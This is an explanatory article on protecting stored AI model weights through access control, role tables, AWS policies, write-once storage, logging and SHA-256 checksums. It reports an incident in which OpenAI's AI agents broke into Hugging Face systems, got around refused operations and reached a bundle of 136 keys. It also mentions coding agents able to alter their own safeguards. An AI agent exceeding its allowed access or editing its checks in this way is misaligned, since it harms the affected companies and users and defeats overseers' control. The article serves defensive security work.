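# Protecting stored AI model weights with access control, checksums, signatures and customer-managed encryption keys

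## What weight files are and what can happen to them

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are stored as large files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the model gives useful output, and then a program saves them to disk. To run the model, a machine reads the files into memory and uses the weights to turn an input into an output. Engineers describe the files as "at rest" when they are on a disk or in object storage (a cloud service that keeps files as named objects), rather than crossing a network or loaded in a running machine's memory.

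Weight files hold nearly everything that training produces. Someone who copies them can run the model without the owner's involvement, someone who edits them changes what the model does for everyone who loads it, and someone who deletes them can leave the owner without a model. The usual protections, which all predate modern AI, are access controls, checksums and signatures that reveal changes, and encryption with a key that the owner controls.

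### Inside a weight file

*Safetensors* documents a common weight file format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. A file in this format has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is text that lists the name, number type, shape and position in the file of each tensor (a block of numbers with a fixed shape). The numbers themselves follow, packed without gaps. In the documentation's example, a 1 × 16 × 256 tensor of 16-bit numbers has 4,096 entries, so it takes up 8,192 bytes.

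Anyone who can read such a file can read the model, because the header names each part of the model and gives its location. The layout has no field for a checksum of the numbers, and the library does not check their values, so the file still loads if an attacker replaces one plausible number with another.

Hugging Face built the safetensors format to replace pickle, the general-purpose Python format that PyTorch, a training library, uses by default. Loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so an attacker who alters one can take over the machine that opens it. A safetensors file contains only data, so the main danger of altering one is that the model will behave differently.

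The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. The running example from here on is a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 140 GB, split into 30 files. Meta's Llama models include close counterparts. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files*, a download listing from a software library, shows 30 weight files, nearly all between 4.3 and 4.7 GB, which total about 131 GB. A hosted copy of the preceding version, *Llama-3-1-70B-Instruct*, comes to 141.1 GB. The models are the same size, but the first listing counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes and the second as a billion, which is a good reason to compare exact byte counts instead of rounded sizes.

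PaddleNLP's listing includes several small files alongside the weights. A 58 KB index records which file holds each tensor, an 873-byte configuration file describes the model's structure, and the tokenizer files, the largest of which is 16.4 MB, define how text is converted into the numeric codes the model takes as input. An attacker who edits the tokenizer can spoil the model's answers without changing any of the 30 weight files, so protection has to cover the whole folder.

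File size depends heavily on the precision of the weights. In Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-FP8*, which uses one byte per parameter, the same model fits in 15 files. Hugging Face's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-GGUF* includes smaller versions of 38.3 GB (roughly four bits per parameter) and 26.4 GB (roughly three). This compression reduces quality somewhat, but a thief may accept the loss. An alarm that goes off when 140 GB leaves the network would miss a 26 GB version of the same model.

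### Where the copies are

Training produces the first and largest copies of the weights. A large training run spreads over many machines that work in step, so one failed machine stalls the whole job. The job therefore saves its state at intervals so that it can restart from the last save (Mazzie, 2026, *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing*). Each save, called a checkpoint, contains the weights, the optimizer state (running figures that the training algorithm keeps for the parameters), the state of the random-number generator and some metadata. In the storage benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium, a checkpoint takes 912 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model and 5.29 TB for a 405-billion-parameter model, most of it optimizer state. For the running example, the checkpoint is six and a half times the size of the finished model. Someone who steals a checkpoint gets both the model and the saved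 state needed to continue training it.

The finished weights then go to a registry, a catalog of released versions, and from there to every machine that serves the model to users. Backups add more copies. If the example model runs on ten machines, with one copy in the registry and one in backup, there are 12 copies and 360 weight files, not counting checkpoints.

Copies of model weights sometimes end up in places nobody planned. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on security for AI laboratories, said in a May 2025 talk that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, and expected the laboratories to move them back into data centers (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). An attacker needs only one copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 ways to steal a model, and points out that such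 a copy can undo otherwise thorough security. Owners also need to know where the copies are to determine who can read them.

### Copying, alteration and loss of access

Copying a weight file leaves the original intact, so the owner may not notice. It is also hard to undo, since nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy. According to RAND, the weights are the thing to guard because reproducing them takes computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. Running a stolen set takes only modest computing power and knowledge of the model's structure, some of which a thief might infer from the files. The thief also escapes the owner's monitoring and can strip out safety training, as Thiergart notes.

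Alteration can be just as hard to notice. The model still loads and responds, but its answers change, perhaps only on certain inputs. Thiergart expects this kind of sabotage to become more attractive as rival developers catch up with one another, because a developer with an equally good model gains little from stealing a rival's and may gain a lot from damaging it.

Loss of access is the harm that owners can most easily cause themselves. An attacker can delete the files or encrypt them for ransom, but a clean-up script can also delete them by mistake, and an owner who encrypts the weights and then loses the key can no longer use them. Extra backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy that a thief could steal.

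Research on the small models inside Apple's operating systems has demonstrated the first two harms on real products. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model artifacts (stored model files and bundles) from six system images and two devices, one of them virtual. Of these, 368 exposed their weights in plaintext, with no encryption that the researchers' software could recognize. The figure depends somewhat on the test, which sampled each block of weights and checked whether the bytes looked like ordinary decimal numbers. Of the 281 blocks that passed, 43 did so only on samples in which every value was the same. The collection also counts a model again for each platform that ships it. Even so, reading many of these models takes no more than opening a file.

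The researchers then edited two models in place. One decides whether a suggestion feature should group events or show the most recent. Its weight file is 208 bytes long, and overwriting four numbers (16 bytes) flipped the prediction on seven of eight test inputs and turned the eighth into a 50/50 tie. The other model predicts whether a user will engage with a widget. Reversing the signs in 64 bytes of its final layer flipped every test prediction from "not engaged" to "engaged".

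To make the edits, Agyemang and colleagues had to get past the seal on the volume that holds Apple's system files, which the device verifies as a whole when it starts. They did this on a jailbroken virtual device, one whose built-in restrictions they had removed. Restarting the device brought the original predictions back. With the seal off, they observed no check of the individual files at loading, and they write that a hash check at that point would have caught all their edits. They did not report this gap to Apple, because exploiting it requires full control of the device. They reported a crash and two leaks of internal metadata, but Apple declined all three reports, saying that none of the issues crossed a security boundary.

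The study shows that editing a file in place leaves its size unchanged, and that just loading the file does not reveal the edit. It does not show that so small an edit could steer a chatbot, because sixteen bytes are 8 percent of a 208-byte file but only about one part in nine billion of the running example.

### What a hash, a signature and encryption each do

A hash function computes a short value, called a digest or checksum, from a file of any length. For example, the Hugging Face page *Llama-3-70B / model-00001-of-00030.safetensors* describes a 4.58 GB weight file whose SHA-256 digest is a 64-character string beginning with 4f104f14. Changing a single bit of the file would produce a completely different digest. However, computing a digest requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the digest stored next to it can hide the change.

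The maker of a model computes a digital signature from the weight files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker can still swap the files, but cannot make a valid signature for the new ones without the private key. Signing does not encrypt the files or make them harder to copy.

Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can recover the numbers. It is the only one of these tools that protects against copying. It does not prevent deletion, and some forms do not reveal tampering.

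The table shows how these tools and access control apply to six attacks. Access control is the set of rules for which people and programs can read, change or delete a file. Each cell applies only under the condition written in it.

| Attack | Access control | Checksums and signatures | Encryption under the owner's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk | Does not touch: the rules run in the storage system, not on the disk | Does not touch: copying changes no file | Stops copying of readable weights, if the key is not on the disk |
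| Leaked storage credential | Stops only what the credential's permissions exclude | Only detects altered or missing files | Stops copying of readable weights, if the credential cannot also use the key |
| Insider with read access | Only detects, through the access log | Does not touch | Does not touch, if the insider's role includes decryption |
| Insider with write access | Only detects, through the access log | Only detects altered or missing files, if the insider cannot replace the digests or sign | Does not touch: the insider can still overwrite or delete |
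| Compromised storage provider | Does not touch: the provider enforces the rules | Only detects altered or missing files, if the digests or the public key come from elsewhere | Stops copying of readable weights, if the provider cannot use the key |
| Attacker on the serving machine | Stops changes to the central copy, if the machine can only read it; does not touch copying | Only detects altered files, before they load | Does not touch: the machine holds the decrypted weights in memory |

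Checksums and signatures help only if a person or program checks them before loading the model and refuses to load it if they don't match. Nothing in the table can restore a deleted file. That requires a backup that the attacker who deleted it cannot reach.

The hardest threats to defend against are an insider with read access and an attacker on the serving machine, because both already have permission to read the weights and usually to decrypt them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

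### How strong an attacker to plan for

An owner worried about a lost laptop needs much less protection than one worried about a foreign intelligence service. The usual terms for these levels of protection come from the 2024 RAND report, which defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. The attacker budgets in the definitions are upper limits for a single operation.

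| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
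| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with state resources |

Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND's 2024 benchmarks include best-effort encryption at SL1 and storage of all keys in a key management system at SL2. In 2026 RAND published a list of controls for SL3. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were around the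 end of SL2 and moving into SL3, but this was one person's estimate and the laboratories do not publish such figures.

The levels measure protection against theft, and RAND leaves alteration and loss of access outside the report's scope. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies, and theft is indeed no longer a risk. Alteration is the risk that matters for these models, because people download mirrored, re-uploaded and compressed copies made by strangers and need to know whether the files are the ones the developer released. Published weights need checksums, signatures and tight control over who can write to the official copy, but they don't need encryption to keep them secret.

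## Deciding who may read, change and delete the files

Only a minority of the people who work with a model need to read its weight files, and fewer need to change or delete them. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this the first line of defense for weights. The paper says that many people end up with access because building a large language model takes many teams.

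The owner lists every copy of the weights, deletes the ones nobody needs, defines roles and writes down what each role may do. The owner then grants the roles for a limited time, logs their use and reviews them periodically.

### Listing the copies

An inventory of the weights needs one line per copy, giving its location, version, exact size in bytes, purpose, owner, planned deletion date, and the people and programs that can read it. A search for large files will find most copies in storage that the owner controls. A search for the 30 original file names could miss a compressed version saved as a single 26 GB file under another name. Download logs help find copies elsewhere, since any machine that downloaded the weights may still have them. Old disks waiting for disposal belong in the inventory too. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide to securing AI systems, recommends tracking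 retired hardware until it is destroyed.

The next step is to remove unneeded copies. RAND (2024) considers moving all copies to a limited number of monitored systems critical from SL2 upward, because many other controls depend on it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also calls for keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. RAND noted in its 2026 follow-up that this approach suits weights better than research know-how, which also spreads through conversations and documents.

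If the ten serving machines in the running example fetch the weights from the registry at each start and hold them only in memory, the number of stored copies falls from 12 to two. Each start is slower, because 140 GB takes at least 112 seconds to arrive at 10 gigabits per second, and ten machines that restart together may have to share the connection. An owner who can't accept the delay can leave the files on the machines' disks, but then each disk needs the same access rules as the registry.

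Deleting a file may not remove every copy of it. Object storage can keep earlier versions after someone deletes the current one, and snapshots and backups hold their own copies. Whoever keeps the inventory should check all three places before removing the file's entry.

### Roles, permissions and sessions

With role-based access control (RBAC), an owner grants file permissions to a role and then assigns people to that role. If 40 people need access to 30 files, the owner gives one role 30 permissions and assigns the 40 people to it, which makes 70 entries. Removing a person means deleting one entry. Granting each person a permission on each file would take 1,200 entries, and an administrator would have to find and delete 30 of them whenever someone left.

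David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed RBAC in 1992. The standard model has four sets:

- U, the users, which here include programs as well as people
- R, the roles
- P, the permissions, each of which pairs an operation with an object, such as (read, version 3 of the weights)
- S, the sessions, each of which is one user's period of activity

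Two relations connect them. User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users hold which roles, and permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions each role carries. A session s belongs to one user and has a set of active roles, active(s), which can include only roles that UA gives that user. The system then applies one test:

session s may use permission p if and only if some role r in active(s) has (p, r) ∈ PA.

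People often hold more than one role, and a session grants only the permissions of the roles active in it. Suppose an engineer is both a researcher and a member of the emergency team, and only the emergency role allows reading the weights. On an ordinary day only the researcher role is active, so neither the engineer nor malicious software on the engineer's laptop can read the weights without first activating the emergency role.

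Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the user, the file and the circumstances. A rule might allow a user to read a file if the user's project matches the file's project, the request comes from the serving network, and the grant has not expired. Role-based access control can express such conditions only by adding a role for each combination, so five projects on four networks would need 20 versions of each role.

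Attributes also have drawbacks. An auditor can find out who can read version 3 by listing the members of each role, but with attributes the auditor has to work out which combinations of facts satisfy the rule. Anyone who can edit a project label can also grant access, perhaps without realizing it. For a small number of very valuable files, roles are the better base, and attributes are most useful for narrowing what a role allows. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes, for a hazard analysis, a lab that combines the two in this way by limiting how long privileged sessions can last and which locations they can come from. The lab's controls are meant to stop only unsophisticated insiders and attackers without state backing.

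### A role table for the example model

The table below gives eight roles for the 70-billion-parameter model. "List" means seeing file names and sizes, and "read" means downloading the stored bytes. "Decrypt" means using the key that turns those bytes back into weights, a permission that the key management service enforces separately. "Change policy" means changing what other roles may do. In this example, the owner encrypts the files before uploading them, so someone who can read but not decrypt gets only scrambled data.

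| Role | List | Read | Write | Delete | Decrypt | Sign | Change policy | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Own run | Own run | Own run, new files only | No | Own run | No | No | Saves checkpoints and restarts from them |
| Researcher | Version names only | No | No | No | No | No | No | Sends requests to a running copy |
| Serving job | No | One version | No | No | One version | No | No | Loads files whose names it already has |
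| Release signer | One finished version | One finished version | Signature file only | No | One finished version | Yes | No | Has to hash the files before signing |
| Storage administrator | All | No | No | After the retention period | No | No | Storage rules, with a second approver | Manages space, not contents |
| Key administrator | No | No | No | No | No | No | Key rules, with a second approver | Controls use of the key but cannot reach the files |
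| Auditor | All | No | No | No | No | No | No | Reads logs and policies, not weights |
| Emergency access | All | All | New copies only | No | No | No | Storage rules, with two approvers | Restores files and repairs faulty rules |

The training job cannot delete anything, but the storage administrator can set a rule that removes checkpoints after, say, a week. Old checkpoints need to be removed because each one takes 912 GB for a model this size, and a job that saves every hour produces almost 22 TB a day. Leaving deletion to the rule means that neither a faulty script nor a stolen job credential can wipe out the whole run at once.

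The emergency role has no decrypt permission either, because restoring a backup only requires copying encrypted files. This works only if the owner encrypts the files before upload. If the storage service encrypts them with a key from the key management service, reading or copying a file typically requires permission to use that key, so the emergency role and the backup program both need decrypt permission.

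Jobs that fine-tune or compress the model can have the permissions in the training job's row, plus permission to read and decrypt the one version they start from. Their output needs an inventory entry and a signature, like any other version.

AI agents also need rows in the table. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a lab where internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and have the technical means to try to change it, and where the deployed model's access to internal resources can grow over time. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider. An agent that works for a researcher should have its own account, with at most the permissions in the researcher's row. If it uses the researcher's login, the log will not show which of them acted.

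### Using a model without reading its files

A researcher can work with the model all day even though the researcher's row is almost empty. The serving job starts under its own account, reads and decrypts the 30 files, and holds the weights in memory. When the researcher sends a prompt to the job's network address, the system checks for one permission, (query, serving address), which the researcher role has. The job then runs the prompt through the model and returns text. The researcher never sends a request to the storage system, which would reject it.

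RAND argues that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights. Its benchmark requires that, from SL3 (the level meant to withstand insiders), authorized users access the weights through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. Shah and colleagues want developers to do standard machine learning work through interfaces that security teams can concentrate on hardening. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on policy for downloadable models, describes environments where outside researchers can use a model without access to its raw weights, as well as programs that allow only vetted researchers to download it.

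The separation fails if the interface accepts arbitrary code. A researcher who can submit any program to a job with read permission effectively has read access, because the program can copy the weights to a shared folder. RAND therefore recommends that the code that handles the weights offer only simple forms of access.

Even a narrow interface reveals some information about the model. Shah and colleagues cite research in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or details of a model's structure by querying it over time. Someone can also train a second model on the first one's answers. Limits on the number of queries per credential, which RAND includes at SL3, slow both methods.

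Some work requires direct access to the weights. For example, interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, may need to inspect or alter individual layers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for RAND's highest security level, puts this work in "weight enclaves" along with training, fine-tuning and serving. An enclave is a network inside a single building that connects to the outside only through tightly controlled boundaries and runs only authorized software. Everything that doesn't need direct access to the weights stays outside the enclave.

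### Separation of duties and second approvals

Separation of duties means dividing a dangerous action so that no one can complete it alone. In the role table, the storage administrator can change who reads the files but cannot decrypt them, and the key administrator can change who decrypts the files but has no access to them. Stealing readable weights by changing permissions would therefore take both administrators. The training job writes the weights and the release signer signs them, so someone who takes over the training job can corrupt a model but cannot sign it for release.

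RBAC expresses this separation of duties as a constraint on which roles a user can hold or activate. A static constraint prevents a user from holding two conflicting roles. A dynamic constraint lets the user hold both but not activate them in the same session. The constraint on the storage and key administrator roles should be static, because under a dynamic one the same person could act as storage administrator in one session and key administrator in the next.

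In most clouds, an account administrator can create or change roles, so one who controls both the storage and the keys can undo the whole division of permissions in the table. Putting the keys in a separate cloud account run by other people removes most of that risk.

Actions that are still too risky for one person to take alone require two people. Someone who needs emergency access files a request that names the role, the files, the reason and the number of hours. The system starts a session only after another person approves the request, and it ends the session automatically. The log records the names of everyone involved. If the policy calls for two approvers, both must be people other than the requester. RAND lists multiparty authorization among its SL3 measures for sensitive interactions with the weights.

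Requiring two approvals has two common weaknesses. Approvers who see twenty requests a day stop reading them, so the requirement should cover few actions. A single administrator who can edit the rule can switch it off, act and switch it back on, so changes to the rule also need two approvals.

### Credentials that expire and accounts for one version

A program proves its identity with a credential, often a string of characters that it sends with each request. A permanent credential works for whoever has it until someone cancels it, while a temporary one expires by itself. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, a program that takes on a role gets credentials that last one hour by default and can be set to last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. A training job that runs for weeks can avoid interruption by requesting new credentials before the old ones expire.

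Setting credentials to expire limits later misuse but does little against a thief who acts immediately. A 140 GB model takes about 19 minutes to copy at 1 gigabit per second, and under two minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A thief with a stolen one-hour credential therefore has time to copy the whole model, unless the storage system also checks where the request comes from.

Programs should have their own identities, called service accounts, and each account used to serve a model should cover only one version. The account for version 3 can read only version 3, so an attacker who takes over a machine serving it can't use its account to read an unreleased version 4. When version 4 replaces version 3, the owner creates a new account and deletes the old one, which also removes any forgotten permissions.

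An AWS policy for such an account could look like this, with invented names for the storage area and the network connection:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadOneModelVersion",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/model-70b/v3/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-0a1b2c3d"
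        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The "Version" line gives the date of the policy language, not the version of the model. "Action" allows only downloading. "Resource" restricts it to the folder for version 3, and "Condition" accepts only requests that arrive through one private network connection, so a stolen credential doesn't work from anywhere else. The policy therefore uses an attribute to narrow what a role can do. A separate grant on the key gives permission to decrypt.

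The policy does not let the account list the folder, because the serving job can take the file names from the model's index. When an account lacks list permission, AWS reports a missing file as "access denied" instead of "not found", so a misspelled file name looks like a permissions problem. This often confuses engineers, and adding broad permissions until the error goes away is the wrong fix.

AWS denies any request that no policy allows, but it combines the permissions from every policy on an account. If someone attaches a second policy that allows all storage operations, the narrow policy above no longer limits what the account can do. A rule that denies access overrides any rule that allows it, so the owner should also attach a rule to the storage area itself that denies read access to every identity not on a short list.

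### Storage that forbids overwriting

Permissions stop most unwanted changes, but administrators can change permissions. Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period, even by users whose permissions would otherwise allow them. AWS's version, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, people with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete the file or shorten the period except by closing the account.

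Compliance mode suits the backup of a released model, since it protects against ransom attacks and careless administrators. It would be a poor choice for hourly checkpoints, because a mistake in the retention period, such as a year instead of a week, would leave the owner paying for thousands of 912 GB files they couldn't delete.

The lock protects only a particular version of a file, so someone with write permission can still upload a different file under the same name. The original survives as an older version, but a program that loads the file by name gets the new one. A serving job should therefore request the version identifier that the owner recorded at release. The owner can also set the storage area to refuse any upload to a name that already exists. An ordinary delete command hides a locked file without destroying it, so a serving job that loads the file by name fails to start until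 someone removes the deletion marker.

RAND recommends keeping backups, especially of logs, in storage that can't be changed. An intruder who can edit the access log can hide the theft of the weights, so the log needs protection from changes at least as much as the weights do.

### Logs, reviews and the ways permissions go wrong

A useful access log records the identity and role behind each request, the operation, the file, the time, the source network, and whether the system allowed the request. Refused requests are worth keeping because they can reveal someone testing what a stolen credential can do. Owners should check that logging is on, because AWS does not record reads of individual files until the owner enables it.

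The model's size gives a simple way to check download totals. A serving machine reads 140 GB each time it starts. If the deployment record shows ten starts in a week, the serving account should have read about 1.4 TB, and 1.54 TB would mean one unexplained full download. Byte totals work better than request counts because download programs often split a large file into many parts. Decoys can also help, and RAND's SL3 benchmark includes honeypots. A convincing weight file that no job ever uses makes a good honeypot because any attempt to read it warrants a call to the person responsible.

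According to Shah and colleagues, a dedicated team at Google DeepMind continuously monitors who has access to each part of the model infrastructure and how they use it, looking for anomalies and for access it can remove. A smaller organization might compare current permissions with the role table every three months and remove any that nobody has used. The table below lists what such a review is likely to find.

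| Failure | How it arises | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited broad role | A permission granted for a whole project also covers the weights folder | More identities can read the files than the role table allows | Calculate the permissions in force for each file, and deny everyone outside the list |
| Long-lived token | Someone makes a permanent credential for a script | A credential is months old, or appears on two unrelated networks | Cancel it and issue temporary ones |
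| Account nobody removed | A person changes teams, or a job ends | An account has read permission but no recent use, or shows use after the person left | Link accounts to personnel records and model versions |
| Backup with looser rules | The backup system copies the files but not their permissions | An identity that the registry refuses can read the backup | Apply the same role table to both |
| Service that reads for others | A service with broad access accepts requests from people without it | The service reads weights without a matching request from an authorized person | Check the original requester's permissions |

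Security engineers call the last of these the confused deputy problem, and it is the hardest to notice. Suppose an evaluation service can read every version of the model so that it can compare them. A researcher who lacks access to an unreleased version asks the service to load it and save it in a shared folder. The storage system allows the request because the service is authorized, and it records only the service's name in the log. The researcher now has the weights, even though every permission matches the table. To prevent this, the service has to pass on the requester's identity, and the read should go ahead only if both the service and the requester have permission. A service that works for many people can achieve the same result by using a separate short session for each request, limited to what the requester may do.

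### What limited access costs researchers

These rules slow researchers down. Someone who could once open the weights and change a layer in an afternoon may now have to wait for approval, or for another engineer to add the operation to an interface. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that security measures are often expensive and can slow development and deployment. They would introduce the expensive ones when tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, because the risk would then justify the expense.

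The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces can reduce the conflict considerably, since researchers who can do their work through an interface lose little by not having the files.

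The same experts disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, and both sides have a case. In the running example, the limit would have to be about 54 kilobytes per second to make copying 140 GB take 30 days. That still allows roughly 9,000 English words per second, which is plenty for a small research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. A thief who first compressed the model to 26.4 GB could copy it in less than six days.

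Known cases provide some evidence about who should get copies of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND, which also counts leaks, found at least one case and arguably two in which the weights of a leading model of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had been giving its weights to researchers who applied for them, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Although these are only two cases, in both the developer had given out the files when access to a running model might have been enough.

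OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a similar trade-off after a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had tightened the configuration of its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It also deactivated and encrypted an internal research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began rotating secrets more widely as a precaution. It advised users to replace their own access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

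The speed of the rotation mattered. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to revoke the exposed credentials, Hugging Face had already done so, and that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's later technical account, adds that some of the credentials had been publicly exposed. A credential that expires within an hour is far less dangerous if someone publishes it by accident.

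*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the companies' successive reports, notes that Hugging Face's access controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. The agents still reached one stored secret that contained 136 keys. Anyone who may read such a bundle gets every key in it, including those for unrelated tasks. If each key had been stored separately, with its own list of readers, the agents would have gained much less from reaching one secret.

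People who download models most needed to know whether the intruders had changed any. Hugging Face said in its July 16 disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and that it had verified its published software as clean. In its fuller report of July 27, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

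Hugging Face has since corrected parts of the July 27 report, but not that finding. One correction made clear that the infrastructure of another company, Modal Labs, had not been compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Others concerned the length of the intrusion and the description of the five datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

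According to the commentary, the agents had obtained write permissions, which makes Hugging Face's finding less reassuring. The company found no unauthorized change that had shipped through its software supply chain, but it based this conclusion on a review of its own records, so outsiders have to trust it. A user who had recorded the digests of a model's files before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 could check those files independently by downloading them again, computing new digests and comparing them with the old ones.

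## Detecting changed files with SHA-256 checksums

When a model is released, its owner computes a SHA-256 digest for every file and stores the digests somewhere safe. Before anyone uses the files again, a program recomputes the digests and compares them with the stored ones. An attacker has almost no chance of changing a file without changing its digest, so a realistic attack targets either a file with no stored digest or the stored digests themselves.

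### How SHA-256 works

NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines SHA-256 as a fixed procedure that turns a file of almost any length into 256 bits. The procedure has five steps:

1. Padding: the program adds a single 1 bit to the end of the file, then zeros until the length is 64 bits short of a multiple of 512, then the original length as a 64-bit number. A file containing only "abc" has 24 bits, so it gets a 1, 423 zeros and the number 24, which makes 512 bits.
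2. Splitting: the program cuts the padded file into blocks of 512 bits, or 64 bytes. A 4.58 GB weight file makes about 71.6 million blocks.
3. Expanding: each block contains sixteen 32-bit words. The program derives 48 more from them, which gives 64 words, W₀ to W₆₃.
4. Mixing: the program keeps a running state of eight 32-bit words, a to h, which start at values set by the standard. It changes them in 64 rounds, using one of the W words in each.
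5. Adding: the program adds the eight words to the values they had before the block and moves on to the next block. After the last block, the eight words are the digest.

A round first computes two temporary values:

T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + Kₜ + Wₜ

T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

The new a is T₁ + T₂, the new e is d + T₁, and each of the other six words takes the old value of the word before it. Each sum keeps only its lowest 32 bits. Kₜ is a constant for that round, and each Σ combines three rotated copies of a word. Ch uses each bit of e to choose between the matching bits of f and g, while Maj takes the majority of the matching bits of a, b and c. A changed bit in the file enters through Wₜ, changes two words of the state in that round, and has usually changed all eight after four rounds.

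The effect is easy to see on a command line:

```sh
$ printf 'hello' | sha256sum
2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824  -
$ printf 'Hello' | sha256sum
185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969  -
```

The two inputs differ by a single bit, but their SHA-256 checksums are different. A large file's checksum also changes after a small edit, such as the 16-byte edit to Apple's model.

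### What it would take to fool the check

Cryptographers distinguish three properties of a hash function. The costs below are rough numbers of hash computations.

| Property | What an attacker would have to do | Cost for SHA-256 | Who would want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Find a file that produces a given digest | 2^256 | Someone who has the digest but not the file |
| Second-preimage resistance | Find a different file with the same digest as a given file | 2^256 for a short file, about 2^230 for a 4.58 GB one | An outsider altering a released file |
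| Collision resistance | Find any two different files with the same digest | 2^128 | An author preparing two versions of a file |

Finding a second preimage takes somewhat less work for a long file because the attacker can aim for any of the 71.6 million intermediate states instead of only the last one. The attack still takes about 2^230 operations, so the reduction makes no practical difference.

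Finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same digest, takes far less computation than matching a given file's digest because the attacker can choose both files. Among q files there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^256, so a match becomes likely when q reaches about 2^128. A machine computing a trillion digests per second would still need around 10 billion billion years to compute that many.

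Collision resistance matters when a model's supplier might be malicious. If a supplier could prepare a clean model and a sabotaged one with the same digest, a reviewer would test the clean model and approve its digest, and the supplier would then deliver the sabotaged one. Weight files leave plenty of room for the adjustments needed to make the digests match, since the last bits of most numbers barely affect the model's answers. An outsider who wants to alter a file that someone else has already released can't use a collision and needs a second preimage.

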